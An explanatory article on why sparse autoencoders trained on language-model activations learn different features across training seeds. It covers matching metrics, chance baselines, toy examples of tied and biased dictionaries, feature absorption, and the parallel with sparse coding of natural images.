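# Why sparse autoencoders find different features on each training run

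## What a sparse autoencoder does and when two of them have learned the same features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and researchers hope these directions correspond to concepts the larger network uses, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. In an early application, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

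A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts, and it strongly affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30% of their features when nothing but the seed differed. If SAEs simply uncovered the concepts that a network uses, the seed would not matter. Interpreting the 30% figure requires knowing when two features count as the same, which depends on what an SAE computes.

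### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer then updates. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many SAE experiments, the list passed between layers has 768 numbers, so each token corresponds to a point in a 768-dimensional space.

Many neurons, the units of a network that each output one number, don't match a single concept, though they are the obvious place to look for one. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on clusters as unrelated as "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, in which short explanations captured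 more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own nearly perpendicular direction, the features interfere little as long as few of them are active at once. On this account, a neuron looks polysemantic because many feature directions have some component along it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's interpretability team trained a network with 30 neurons to remember 400 features. When many features were active together, the trained network represented 30 of them with one neuron each and lost the rest. When features were rare, several shared the same neurons. Not everyone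 accepts this account. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in an October 2026 essay that most neurons already have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a large stock, then a search for such sums might turn up the stock. An SAE carries out that search with two layers of weights. The encoder takes an activation vector h, multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies what is left by a second matrix D and adds a bias c, which gives the reconstruction ĥ:

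z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The list z is the code for that input. Each column of D, scaled to length 1, is an atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. A latent is one row of E together with the matching column of D. In the main experiments of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave an SAE 16,384 latents for GPT-2's activations and let 64 of them be non-zero for any one token. Its dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the activations have dimensions.

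Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, with weight α. Neither term depends on whether an atom means anything to a person or whether the larger network uses it.

The common architectures differ in how they obtain sparsity.

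- ReLU with an L1 penalty: σ replaces negative values by zero, and S(z) is the sum of the absolute latent values.
- TopK: σ keeps the k largest values for each input and discards the rest, which makes a penalty unnecessary.
- BatchTopK: the same rule covers a whole batch of inputs at once, so one input can use more than k latents and another fewer.
- JumpReLU: each latent has a learned threshold of its own, and values below it become zero.

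### Differences that do not matter

Two SAEs can have very different weights and still have the same features. Paulo and Belrose point out that if you shuffle the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and shuffle the columns of its decoder to match, the result computes the same function with the same features. Only the numbering changes, so latent 5 in the original may be latent 9,000 in the shuffled copy. There is no reason to expect two runs from different seeds to number their latents alike, so comparing latents by index can't show whether the runs learned the same features.

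The scale and sign of a decoder column are also arbitrary. Doubling the column and halving the corresponding latent value leaves their product unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating two dictionaries A and A′ as equivalent if A′ = APΛ, where P reorders the columns and Λ multiplies each column by some non-zero number, possibly negative.

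Standard training removes part of this freedom. Fixing every atom at length 1 sets the scale. With an L1 penalty, this also prevents training from lowering the loss by growing the atoms and shrinking the latent values, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The sign is fixed because a reversed atom would need a negative latent value to compensate, and σ allows only non-negative values. Only the order of the atoms remains free, so comparing two autoencoders requires pairing up their atoms.

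### Pairing the atoms of two runs

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two atoms, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest way to pair atoms is to match each one from the first run with the atom from the second that has the highest cosine with it, but several atoms may then share the same partner. The alternative is a one-to-one pairing that makes the total similarity as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility, but it is slow for large dictionaries. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for 65,536 atoms. The approach predates SAEs, and *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012) used it to compare a learned dictionary with a known one, ignoring the order and sign of the atoms.

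An example with three atoms a side shows how much the choice can matter. Let the first run learn

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1)

and the second

b₁ = (0, 0, 1), b₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), b₃ = (0.6, −0.8, 0).

All six have length 1, so each cosine is just the sum of the products of the coordinates.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.96 | −0.28 |
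| a₃ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₂, at cosines of 0.80 and 0.96, and a₃ with b₁, at 1.00. A one-to-one pairing can use b₂ only once. Pairing b₂ with a₁ would leave a₂ with b₃, which it barely resembles. The highest total cosine comes from pairing a₁ with b₃ (0.60), a₂ with b₂ (0.96) and a₃ with b₁ (1.00).

Counting shared features requires a cut-off on cosine similarity. Most of this literature uses 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a generous allowance for "the same direction". *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it, with nearest-neighbour matching. In the example, all three atoms of the first run have a counterpart under nearest-neighbour matching, but only two do under one-to-one pairing. The nearest-neighbour count also depends on which run one starts from. Starting from the second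 run, it drops to two because the best match for b₃ has a cosine of only 0.60.

Song and colleagues avoid the cut-off and report an average, which they call the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC = (1/m) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where m is the number of atoms in each dictionary. For the example it comes to (0.60 + 0.96 + 1.00)/3 ≈ 0.85. The absolute value is there to forgive sign flips. With non-negative codes it is slightly too forgiving, because there an atom and its reverse are different features.

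So one pair of dictionaries yields 100%, 67% or 0.85, depending on the measure. On real SAEs, the two ways of pairing features differ much less than this. Gerasimov and colleagues found that nearest neighbours and the Hungarian algorithm picked out nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978, and Paulo and Belrose also saw little change between the two methods. A separate choice is which pairs to count as shared. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and count a feature as shared only if both runs choose the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. The cosine condition is needed because the algorithm has to give every atom a partner, even if the match is poor. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*,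 where they note that the encoder and decoder can give the same pairing even when the paired directions are far apart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports the average best cosine, the share of atoms above 0.7 and the strict two-sided count together.

All of these measures compare weights. Another approach is to check whether paired latents fire on the same inputs. For SAEs trained on an image model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired latents by how strongly they responded to 50,000 images. Architectures ranked the same for consistency as they had when latents were paired by decoder direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing whether removing either member of a pair changes the model's output in the same way.

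### What unrelated atoms would score

How poor a matched cosine of 0.3 is depends on what two unrelated dictionaries would reach. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) shows that the angles between random directions in high dimensions cluster around 90 degrees and, suitably rescaled, follow a bell curve. The cosine of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

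The nearest neighbour, however, is the best of m tries. The largest of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so random atoms should reach a best cosine of about

√(2 ln m / d).

For m = 16,384 and d = 768, ln m is 9.70 and the formula gives 0.16. This is slightly too high at this size, where a finer estimate gives about 0.14. One-to-one pairing lowers the figure further because atoms cannot share a partner. Liu derived a more exact baseline from the same idea in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* and found it within 0.03% of measured values for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

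A matched cosine of 0.7 is far above the chance level of 0.16. In small toy experiments, however, a score that would be impressive on GPT-2 can be no better than chance, because with 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions the average best absolute cosine is just under 0.7. This is a good reason to follow *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares every stability score with its own random baseline. In some of its shorter training runs, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of chance.

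### Agreement between runs and recovery of true features

Suppose the larger network has one true dictionary. If two runs both recover it, they match each other up to harmless differences, so runs that disagree cannot all have recovered it. For example, if two atoms each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true feature, each lies within about 18 degrees of it. The atoms are then at most about 36 degrees apart, and their cosine with each other is at least 0.80. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.5 therefore cannot both match the same true feature that closely.

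When SAEs have more latents than there are true features, their full dictionaries can differ between runs even if every run has found nearly all of those features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known features. The learned atoms scored 0.95 when matched against the true features, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to several latents matching one feature about equally well, so that different runs end up with different selections.

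Agreement between runs does not show that they have found the true features. Suppose two true features point in perpendicular directions and always occur together, each with strength 1. An SAE can represent them with two latents, for an L1 penalty of 2, or with a single latent whose atom points halfway between them, for a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the merged atom gives the lower loss, and every run that minimises the loss will learn it. The runs then agree completely on a direction that is neither feature. Its cosine with each of them is 0.71, so it would pass for a match by the usual cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no training on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together.

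An SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the true features. On artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found SAEs that captured 71% of the activations' variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs from independent starting points on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. Every SAE reconstructed its input almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features. The typical learned atom had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest true feature, below the 0.95 that Plascencia required for a match. All 200 failed in the same way, but that alone does not show that they learned the same atoms.

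Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a random fraction of it converge on the same features, up to order, as the data grow. The proof assumes that both runs minimise the same loss, that every dictionary which minimises this loss contains the same features, and that training approaches a minimum. If several different dictionaries share the lowest loss, even perfect training will find whichever one the seed leads to. If there is a single best dictionary, training may still stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist, and the starting weights influence which one. The assumptions don't require the best dictionary to be the true one, so they can all hold even when the loss is always lower with the merged atom.

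## Small dictionaries worked by hand: what reconstruction and sparsity leave open

Ghosh and colleagues assume that every dictionary with the lowest loss contains the same features. Whether that is true depends on the data and on the kind of sparsity. For two or three atoms in a plane, you can check it with pen and paper. The four cases below illustrate this with invented, noise-free data.

### Reconstruction alone

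Let the activation vectors be the columns of a matrix X and their codes the columns of Z, and ignore the biases for now. Perfect reconstruction means X = DZ. If A is any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes), then

X = DZ = (DA)(A⁻¹Z)

so the dictionary DA with the codes A⁻¹Z reconstructs the data exactly as well as D with Z.

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the data include (2, 0) and (0, 3), so that each vector is its own code. Let A be a rotation by 45 degrees. The atoms become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the codes become (1.41, −1.41) and (2.12, 2.12), and multiplying them out gives (2, 0) and (0, 3) again. Any other angle would work too, and so would a matrix that skews the atoms. These dictionaries share only the subspace their atoms span, which is the set of vectors they can build and here is the whole plane. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs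 to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) recall the classical result that a linear autoencoder with no more latents than activation dimensions finds the subspace in which the data vary most, but its decoder is determined only up to an invertible matrix.

One of the rotated codes contains a negative number, which ReLU would set to zero. To prevent this, the encoder bias can add 10 to every latent, and the decoder bias can subtract ten times the sum of the atoms. Both latents are then positive on every input, so ReLU changes nothing and the reconstruction is still perfect. Without a sparsity term, the loss doesn't penalize keeping both latents active.

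Counting non-zero latents distinguishes the two dictionaries. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 3) need one latent each with the original atoms and two each after the rotation. For A to preserve the count, A⁻¹ must map (1, 0) and (0, 1) each to a vector with a single non-zero entry. These vectors are the columns of A⁻¹, and their non-zero entries lie in different rows because A⁻¹ is invertible. Such a matrix can only swap and rescale the atoms, so the remaining differences are harmless.

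This argument needs inputs in which each atom occurs alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the same reason for using sparsity, which is that most rotations destroy it if inputs tend to activate one coordinate at a time. A code that uses all its coordinates on every input has no sparsity for a rotation to destroy. If the data contained only vectors like (2, 1) and (1, 3), the original and the rotated atoms would both need two latents per input, so counting active latents would not distinguish them.

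An overcomplete dictionary also allows many codes for one input, even when the atoms are fixed. Three atoms at 0°, 120° and 240° sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The vector (1, 0) has the code (1, 0, 0), but also (1.5, 0.5, 0.5). Sparsity selects (1, 0, 0) here, but in general the sparse code is unique only under conditions such as low similarity between atoms, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

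A sparse activation function doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that if there are more latents than true features, many solutions reach zero reconstruction error, and some contain none of the true features. In one of the paper's artificial examples with four known directions, the loss was close to zero, but the learned directions did not line up with the true ones.

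### A circle that looks the same from every angle

Now let the data lie uniformly on a circle of radius 1, and allow one active latent per input. The dictionary has m evenly spaced atoms. If an input lies at an angle θ from its nearest atom, the best latent value is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. The angle θ is spread evenly between −a and a, where a = π/m is half the gap between neighbouring atoms. The mean error is therefore

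(1/2a) ∫ sin² θ dθ = 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a)

with the integral running from −a to a. A TopK SAE with k = 1 reaches this value if its encoder rows equal its atoms and its biases are zero, since the largest latent then belongs to the nearest atom and has exactly the right size.

Spacing the atoms evenly gives the lowest error. If you move one atom towards a neighbour, the error falls less for inputs in the narrower gap than it rises for those in the wider gap. But rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves the error the same, so the first atom can go anywhere, and there is a continuous family of equally good dictionaries.

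How different two of these dictionaries look depends on how many atoms they have. They match worst when one is rotated relative to the other by half the gap between neighboring atoms.

| Atoms | Mean squared error | Matched cosine, half a gap apart | Matched cosine, average over random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

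The tie is as exact with eight atoms as with three, but comparing atoms would hardly detect it. Even with four atoms, the worst case passes the usual cut-off of 0.7.

The value of 0.50 comes from signed cosines, as does the stability score of Wang and colleagues. PW-MCC uses absolute cosines and would give a perfect 1.0, because turning the three atoms by 60 degrees points each one opposite an old one.

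A dictionary and all its rotated copies have the same loss, and adding an L1 penalty or increasing k would not change that. The reconstruction error and the latent values depend only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. A rotation preserves these, and the rotated data have the same distribution as the original data.

Trained SAEs do divide circles up in this way. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points of a circle. Each latent fired on its own arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, the latents no longer divided the circle into arcs, and the loss levelled off early. In the hand-worked case, varying the distance would only rescale the errors, because the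 one active latent can take any size. How closely trained SAEs match the hand-worked case therefore depends on the sparsity rule and the shape of the data.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found shapes of this kind in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with days of the week arranged in a cycle and colours on a curved surface with hue running around it. The shapes also affect the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the output tokens changed smoothly. They suggest that separate runs may learn different features because one shape can be tiled in several equivalent ways.

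Real concepts rarely fill a circle evenly, and any unevenness weakens the tie between solutions. Suppose seven days sit at equal distances around the circle, with nothing between them. Seven latents can then take one day each with no error, which removes the tie. With only three latents, the best solution gives three neighbouring days to one latent and two days to each of the others. There are seven ways to choose the group of three, all with a mean error of 0.282, so the tie is between seven separate solutions rather than a continuous family.

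If the data are slightly uneven, the rotations nearly tie. When the data are 1% denser than average at 0°, 120° and 240°, and correspondingly less dense halfway between, three evenly spaced atoms have a mean error of 0.292 at the best rotation and 0.295 at the worst. A run that ends at the worst rotation therefore has only about 1% more reconstruction error than one that finds the best.

### A quadrant where L1 and TopK differ

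In the third illustration, the data fill the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. The SAE has two latents and can use both on each input. Atoms at 0° and 90° reconstruct every input exactly, with the input's coordinates as the code. Atoms at −15° and 105° also reconstruct every input exactly, because the quadrant lies between them and so every point in it is a sum of the two atoms with positive weights.

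TopK with k = 2 favors neither dictionary, because both achieve zero error within its limit of two active latents. The same is true of any pair of atoms that encloses the quadrant and spans less than 180 degrees. Some of these pairs are far from the original. With atoms at −60° and 90°, for instance, one atom matches its counterpart perfectly, but the other has a cosine similarity of only 0.50.

The L1 penalty does distinguish them. For x = (1, 1), atoms at 0° and 90° give latent values of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. The atoms at −15° and 105° partly cancel each other, so they need values of 1.41 each, for a total of 2.83. This is not special to one input. If both atoms turn outward by an angle φ, the sum of the latent values for any input is

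(x₁ + x₂) / (cos φ − sin φ)

At 15 degrees the denominator is 0.71, so every input in the quadrant costs 41% more.

When the data fill the quadrant smoothly, the total loss is lowest with the atoms turned slightly inward from 0° and 90°. Turning them to 10° and 80°, for example, lowers the L1 penalty on (1, 1) from 2 to 1.73, but the atoms can no longer exactly reconstruct inputs close to the edges. An input of (1, 0) would have a squared error of 0.03. For a small turn, the reduction in the penalty is proportional to the angle, while the error grows with the square of the angle and affects only inputs in the two thin wedges outside the atoms. Some inward turn therefore always lowers the total loss. The L1 penalty breaks the tie but also shifts the answer slightly, in the same direction for every seed.

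TopK could also distinguish the dictionaries if its limit were tight enough. An input of (1, 0) needs one latent when the atoms lie at 0° and 90°, but two, with values of 1.12 and 0.30, when they lie at −15° and 105°. With k = 2, TopK allows both solutions and doesn't favor the one that uses fewer latents. BatchTopK applies its limit across a batch of inputs, so a latent saved on one input can be used to reduce the error on another. The dictionaries therefore tie because the limit allows more latents than the data require. Whether this makes TopK SAEs less reproducible on language models is an empirical question.

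### A feature that only occurs together with another

In the fourth illustration, the wrong dictionary clearly has the lowest loss. Let a and b be perpendicular features of length 1, and let b occur only when a is present. Half of the inputs are a, and the other half are a + b.

The dictionary {a, b} represents both features correctly. It uses one latent for a and two for a + b, an average of 1.5. The dictionary {a, (a + b)/√2} replaces b with an atom halfway between the two features, and reconstructs every input perfectly with only one latent. The average L1 penalty falls from 1.5 to (1 + 1.41)/2 ≈ 1.21.

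No other dictionary can match this. If all atoms have length 1, the latent values of a code can never add up to less than the length of the vector they build, just as a detour is never shorter than the straight line. The sum equals the length only if every active atom points in the same direction as the vector. A dictionary must therefore contain the directions a and a + b to reach the minimum for both kinds of input. The argument also covers the full loss, which allows some reconstruction error in exchange for a smaller penalty. Every run that finds the lowest loss learns the same two atoms, so the match between runs is 1.0 even though none has learned b. The merged atom discussed earlier, for two features that always occur together, is the limiting case in which a never appears alone.

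Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives from the L1 objective that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is. The dictionary {a, b} breaks this rule because its latent for b is active only when the latent for a is. The analysis allows the code to be whatever minimises the loss, so the result follows from the objective and the data rather than from a poor encoder.

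Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect feature absorption, because the latent for the more specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one. In their proof, they add a fraction δ of a to the atom for b and shrink the latent for a by the same fraction whenever b is present. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect and the L1 penalty falls steadily. They leave the merged atom at its natural length of 1.41, so their formula gives a drop from 1.5 to 1 in this example. If the atom is rescaled to length 1, the penalty falls less, but it still falls at every step. An SAE that starts at the correct dictionary would therefore move away from it at once.

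Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature appeared only together with a second, more general one, the first feature's latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the first feature was present. The latents for the other two features were still correct.

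The same pattern appears in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but on "short", a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's atom, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect largely vanished when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its atom beforehand. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some that used TopK. Larger and sparser SAEs showed more of it.

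Absorption doesn't require perfectly tidy data. When the strength of the general feature varied in their small experiments, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature appeared alone in 5% of its occurrences, the general latent fell to 0.67 on inputs containing both features. The learned atoms were still mixtures, but less extreme.

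The strength of the sparsity penalty can also decide which representation wins. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a general concept such as fruit with several specific ones such as apple, banana and pear, and uses the word absorption for a shared family direction that replaces the separate ones. If n specific concepts are active and each differs from the family direction by an amount r, the two representations cost the same at a penalty weight of

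α = r² n / (n − 1)

At this weight, the reduction in the sparsity penalty from using n − 1 fewer latents equals the reconstruction error from leaving out n differences, each contributing r². With n = 3 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Separate latents have lower loss below the threshold, and the shared direction has lower loss above it. The two losses are equal only at the threshold, but they are nearly equal close to it.

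### Which differences depend on the seed

None of the four illustrations includes a local optimum. Tang and colleagues give a small example with two perpendicular features that never occur together, two latents, and one active latent at a time. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other never fires. The total squared error over the two features is 1. Assigning one latent to each feature would reduce it to 0, but no small change to the weights helps, because the unused latent would first need a larger activation than the one in use. A run that starts near this solution can stay there while another reaches zero error.

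| Situation | Loss of the competing dictionaries | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in a different order | Equal | Agree once atoms are paired |
| Evenly filled circle | Equal at every rotation | Can disagree |
| Quadrant, TopK with k = 2 | Equal for all enclosing pairs | Can disagree |
| Quadrant, L1 | Lowest slightly inside the edges | Agree if training succeeds |
| b only with a, L1 | 1.21 for the merged atom, 1.5 for the true features | Agree on the wrong atom |
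| One latent stuck on two features | 1 when stuck, 0 at the best solution | Can disagree |

Only ties and local optima make the result depend on the seed. Comparing the losses of two runs on the same data helps to tell these apart. A clear difference means that at least one run has stopped short of the best solution. Equal losses with different atoms could come from a tie or from two local optima that happen to be equally good. Detecting a consistent bias such as absorption takes outside knowledge of the features, like the first-letter labels that Chanin and colleagues used.

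Two dictionaries can tie for the lowest error even when both are biased away from the underlying features. Suppose features b and c occur only with a, and the inputs a, a + b and a + c are equally common. With two latents, only one of them active at a time, one optimal dictionary uses the first latent for a + c and the second for a compromise between a and a + b. Swapping b and c gives a different dictionary with the same error. Neither dictionary contains b or c as a separate direction, and which dictionary a run learns can depend on the seed.

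Real activations violate most of the assumptions behind these calculations. Their features vary in strength, and superposition means that the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Data seldom have the exact symmetry of a circle, so near ties are more plausible than perfect ones. Reconstruction is never perfect, so small errors can outweigh small differences in sparsity. The calculations also assume that the encoder finds the best code. An SAE's encoder is a single matrix followed by a simple cut-off, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that this is probably too simple to compute the usual sparse-coding solutions. Two dictionaries that tie under ideal codes may therefore have different losses in an actual SAE, if its encoder finds better codes for one than for the other.

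## Sparse coding of natural images: the same kind of filters, a different set each run

Photographs naturally have the continuous symmetry of the circle example, since the edge of a tree trunk can lie at any position and angle. The SAE objective also comes from work on photographs. In the 1990s, neuroscientists minimised reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on small patches of photographs to try to explain why certain brain cells respond as they do.

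These cells, called simple cells, are in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A simple cell responds to a small part of the visual field (it is localised), to edges or stripes at a particular angle (oriented) and to a limited range of stripe widths (band-pass).

### The 1996 experiment

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether requiring sparsity is enough to produce all three properties. They took ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, each 512 pixels square, and filtered them to keep coarse patterns from dominating the error and to remove the finest ones. They then cut 16 × 16 pixel patches from these, so each input was a list of 256 numbers, and learned 192 atoms. Each atom is also a 16 × 16 picture, which vision researchers call a filter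 or a basis function.

The cost for one patch was

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/s)

where I is the patch, φᵢ are the filters, aᵢ are their coefficients and s is a constant that sets the scale. The first sum runs over the pixels. With S(x) = |x|, the second term is the L1 penalty. Olshausen and Field also tried log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got similar filters each time. All three functions make it cheaper to concentrate a code in few coefficients. Under log(1 + x²), the code (1, 1) costs 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, while the equally long code (1.41, 0) costs ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Unlike the latents of a ReLU SAE, the coefficients can be negative, so one filter serves for both a dark-to-light edge and its reverse.

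Training started from random filters. For each patch, an iterative optimiser searched for the best coefficients while the filters stayed fixed. After every 100 patches, the filters moved slightly in the direction that reduced the remaining error. They settled after about 4,000 updates.

Apart from the coarsest ones, nearly all the learned filters were localised, oriented and band-pass. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, produces components that stretch across the whole patch instead of filters like these. Its components look the same even when the images lose their edges, as long as they keep their mix of coarse and fine patterns.

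The sparseness of the codes is weaker evidence than the shape of the filters. Kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large, was 20 for the coefficients with trained filters. But it was already 7.0 with random filters, because the optimiser makes the code as sparse as it can for any given filters.

### What recurs from run to run

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, repeated the experiment on 12 × 12 patches with a related algorithm, once with 144 filters and once with 288. The filters started as small random blobs, and the paper reports that completely random starting filters gave similar results more slowly. Most of the learned filters resembled Gabor functions, which are striped patterns that fade toward the edges following a bell curve, and together they covered the range of positions,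 orientations and scales.

Their remark about random starts concerns this overall result and doesn't establish that a filter at one exact position and angle comes back in the next run. It is fairly safe to infer from the structure of images that the individual filters differ between runs, but this is not a measurement like Paulo and Belrose's.

The spread of filters across scales recurs only when the method stays the same. Lewicki and Olshausen's filters covered the scales fairly smoothly, whereas the 1996 filters clustered at low, medium and high frequencies. Bell and Sejnowski's filters, learned by another method, tended towards the finest scales. Lewicki and Olshausen suggest that different assumptions about noise and sparsity could explain this variation.

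Olshausen and Field also trained on artificial images built from a fixed list of parts: single pixels, gratings that fill the patch, or overlapping Gabor functions. Starting from random filters, the algorithm recovered the parts in all three cases. So a random start doesn't prevent recovery when the images, unlike natural ones, are built from a fixed list of parts.

### Shifting a whole dictionary

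If you move every filter in a trained dictionary one pixel to the right, the dictionary should do almost as well as before. The patches come from arbitrary places in the photographs, so an edge is about as likely to appear at one position as at the next. The small loss comes from the borders of the patch, where some filters lose a column of pixels on the right and a gap opens on the left.

A finite dictionary has to divide up this continuum, and it can do so in many ways. Lewicki and Olshausen point out that a set of Gabor functions can distinguish angles finely and cover position coarsely, or the reverse. Learning determines this trade-off, but a slightly shifted version of the same tiling should fit the images about as well.

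The tie is close but not exact. Besides the border, the pixel grid favours some orientations. Lewicki and Olshausen found that their filters tended to line up vertically and horizontally, and they suspect that the square grid caused this, not the landscapes. Such small asymmetries could keep part of the tiling in the same place on every run.

A one-pixel shift barely changes the loss, but it can change the filters a great deal by the measure used for SAEs. Let a Gabor filter have stripes with a period of ℓ pixels under a bell curve with standard deviation w. If you shift it by d pixels across its stripes, its cosine with the original is approximately

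exp(−d²/4w²) · cos(2πd/ℓ)

Setting w to half the period gives a bandwidth of about 1.1 octaves, the average that Olshausen and Field found.

| Shift across the stripes | Cosine, period of 6 pixels | Cosine, period of 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1 pixel | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 pixels | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Fine filters are the most common. In Lewicki and Olshausen's smaller dictionary, 117 of the 144 filters had periods between roughly 3 and 7 pixels. If a filter with a period of 6 pixels shifted by one pixel, its cosine similarity with the original would fall well below the usual cut-off of 0.7. The matched cosine between two real runs could still be higher, because another filter in the second dictionary may be closer.

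The dictionary as a whole has this freedom, but a single filter can't change independently of the others. In one comparison, Lewicki and Olshausen replaced each learned filter with the Gabor function that fitted it best. They report the quality of the fit for one dictionary, where the average squared error was 8%. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96, an excellent match by the standards of SAE comparisons. Yet for a dictionary of 64 filters on 8 × 8 patches, the replacement raised the estimated code length from 4.69 to 5.86 bits per pixel. That is longer than the 5.48 for an ordinary Fourier basis, which consists of plain waves and isn't learned from data. The slightly distorted filters no longer fitted together, and reconstructing fine detail took very large coefficients.

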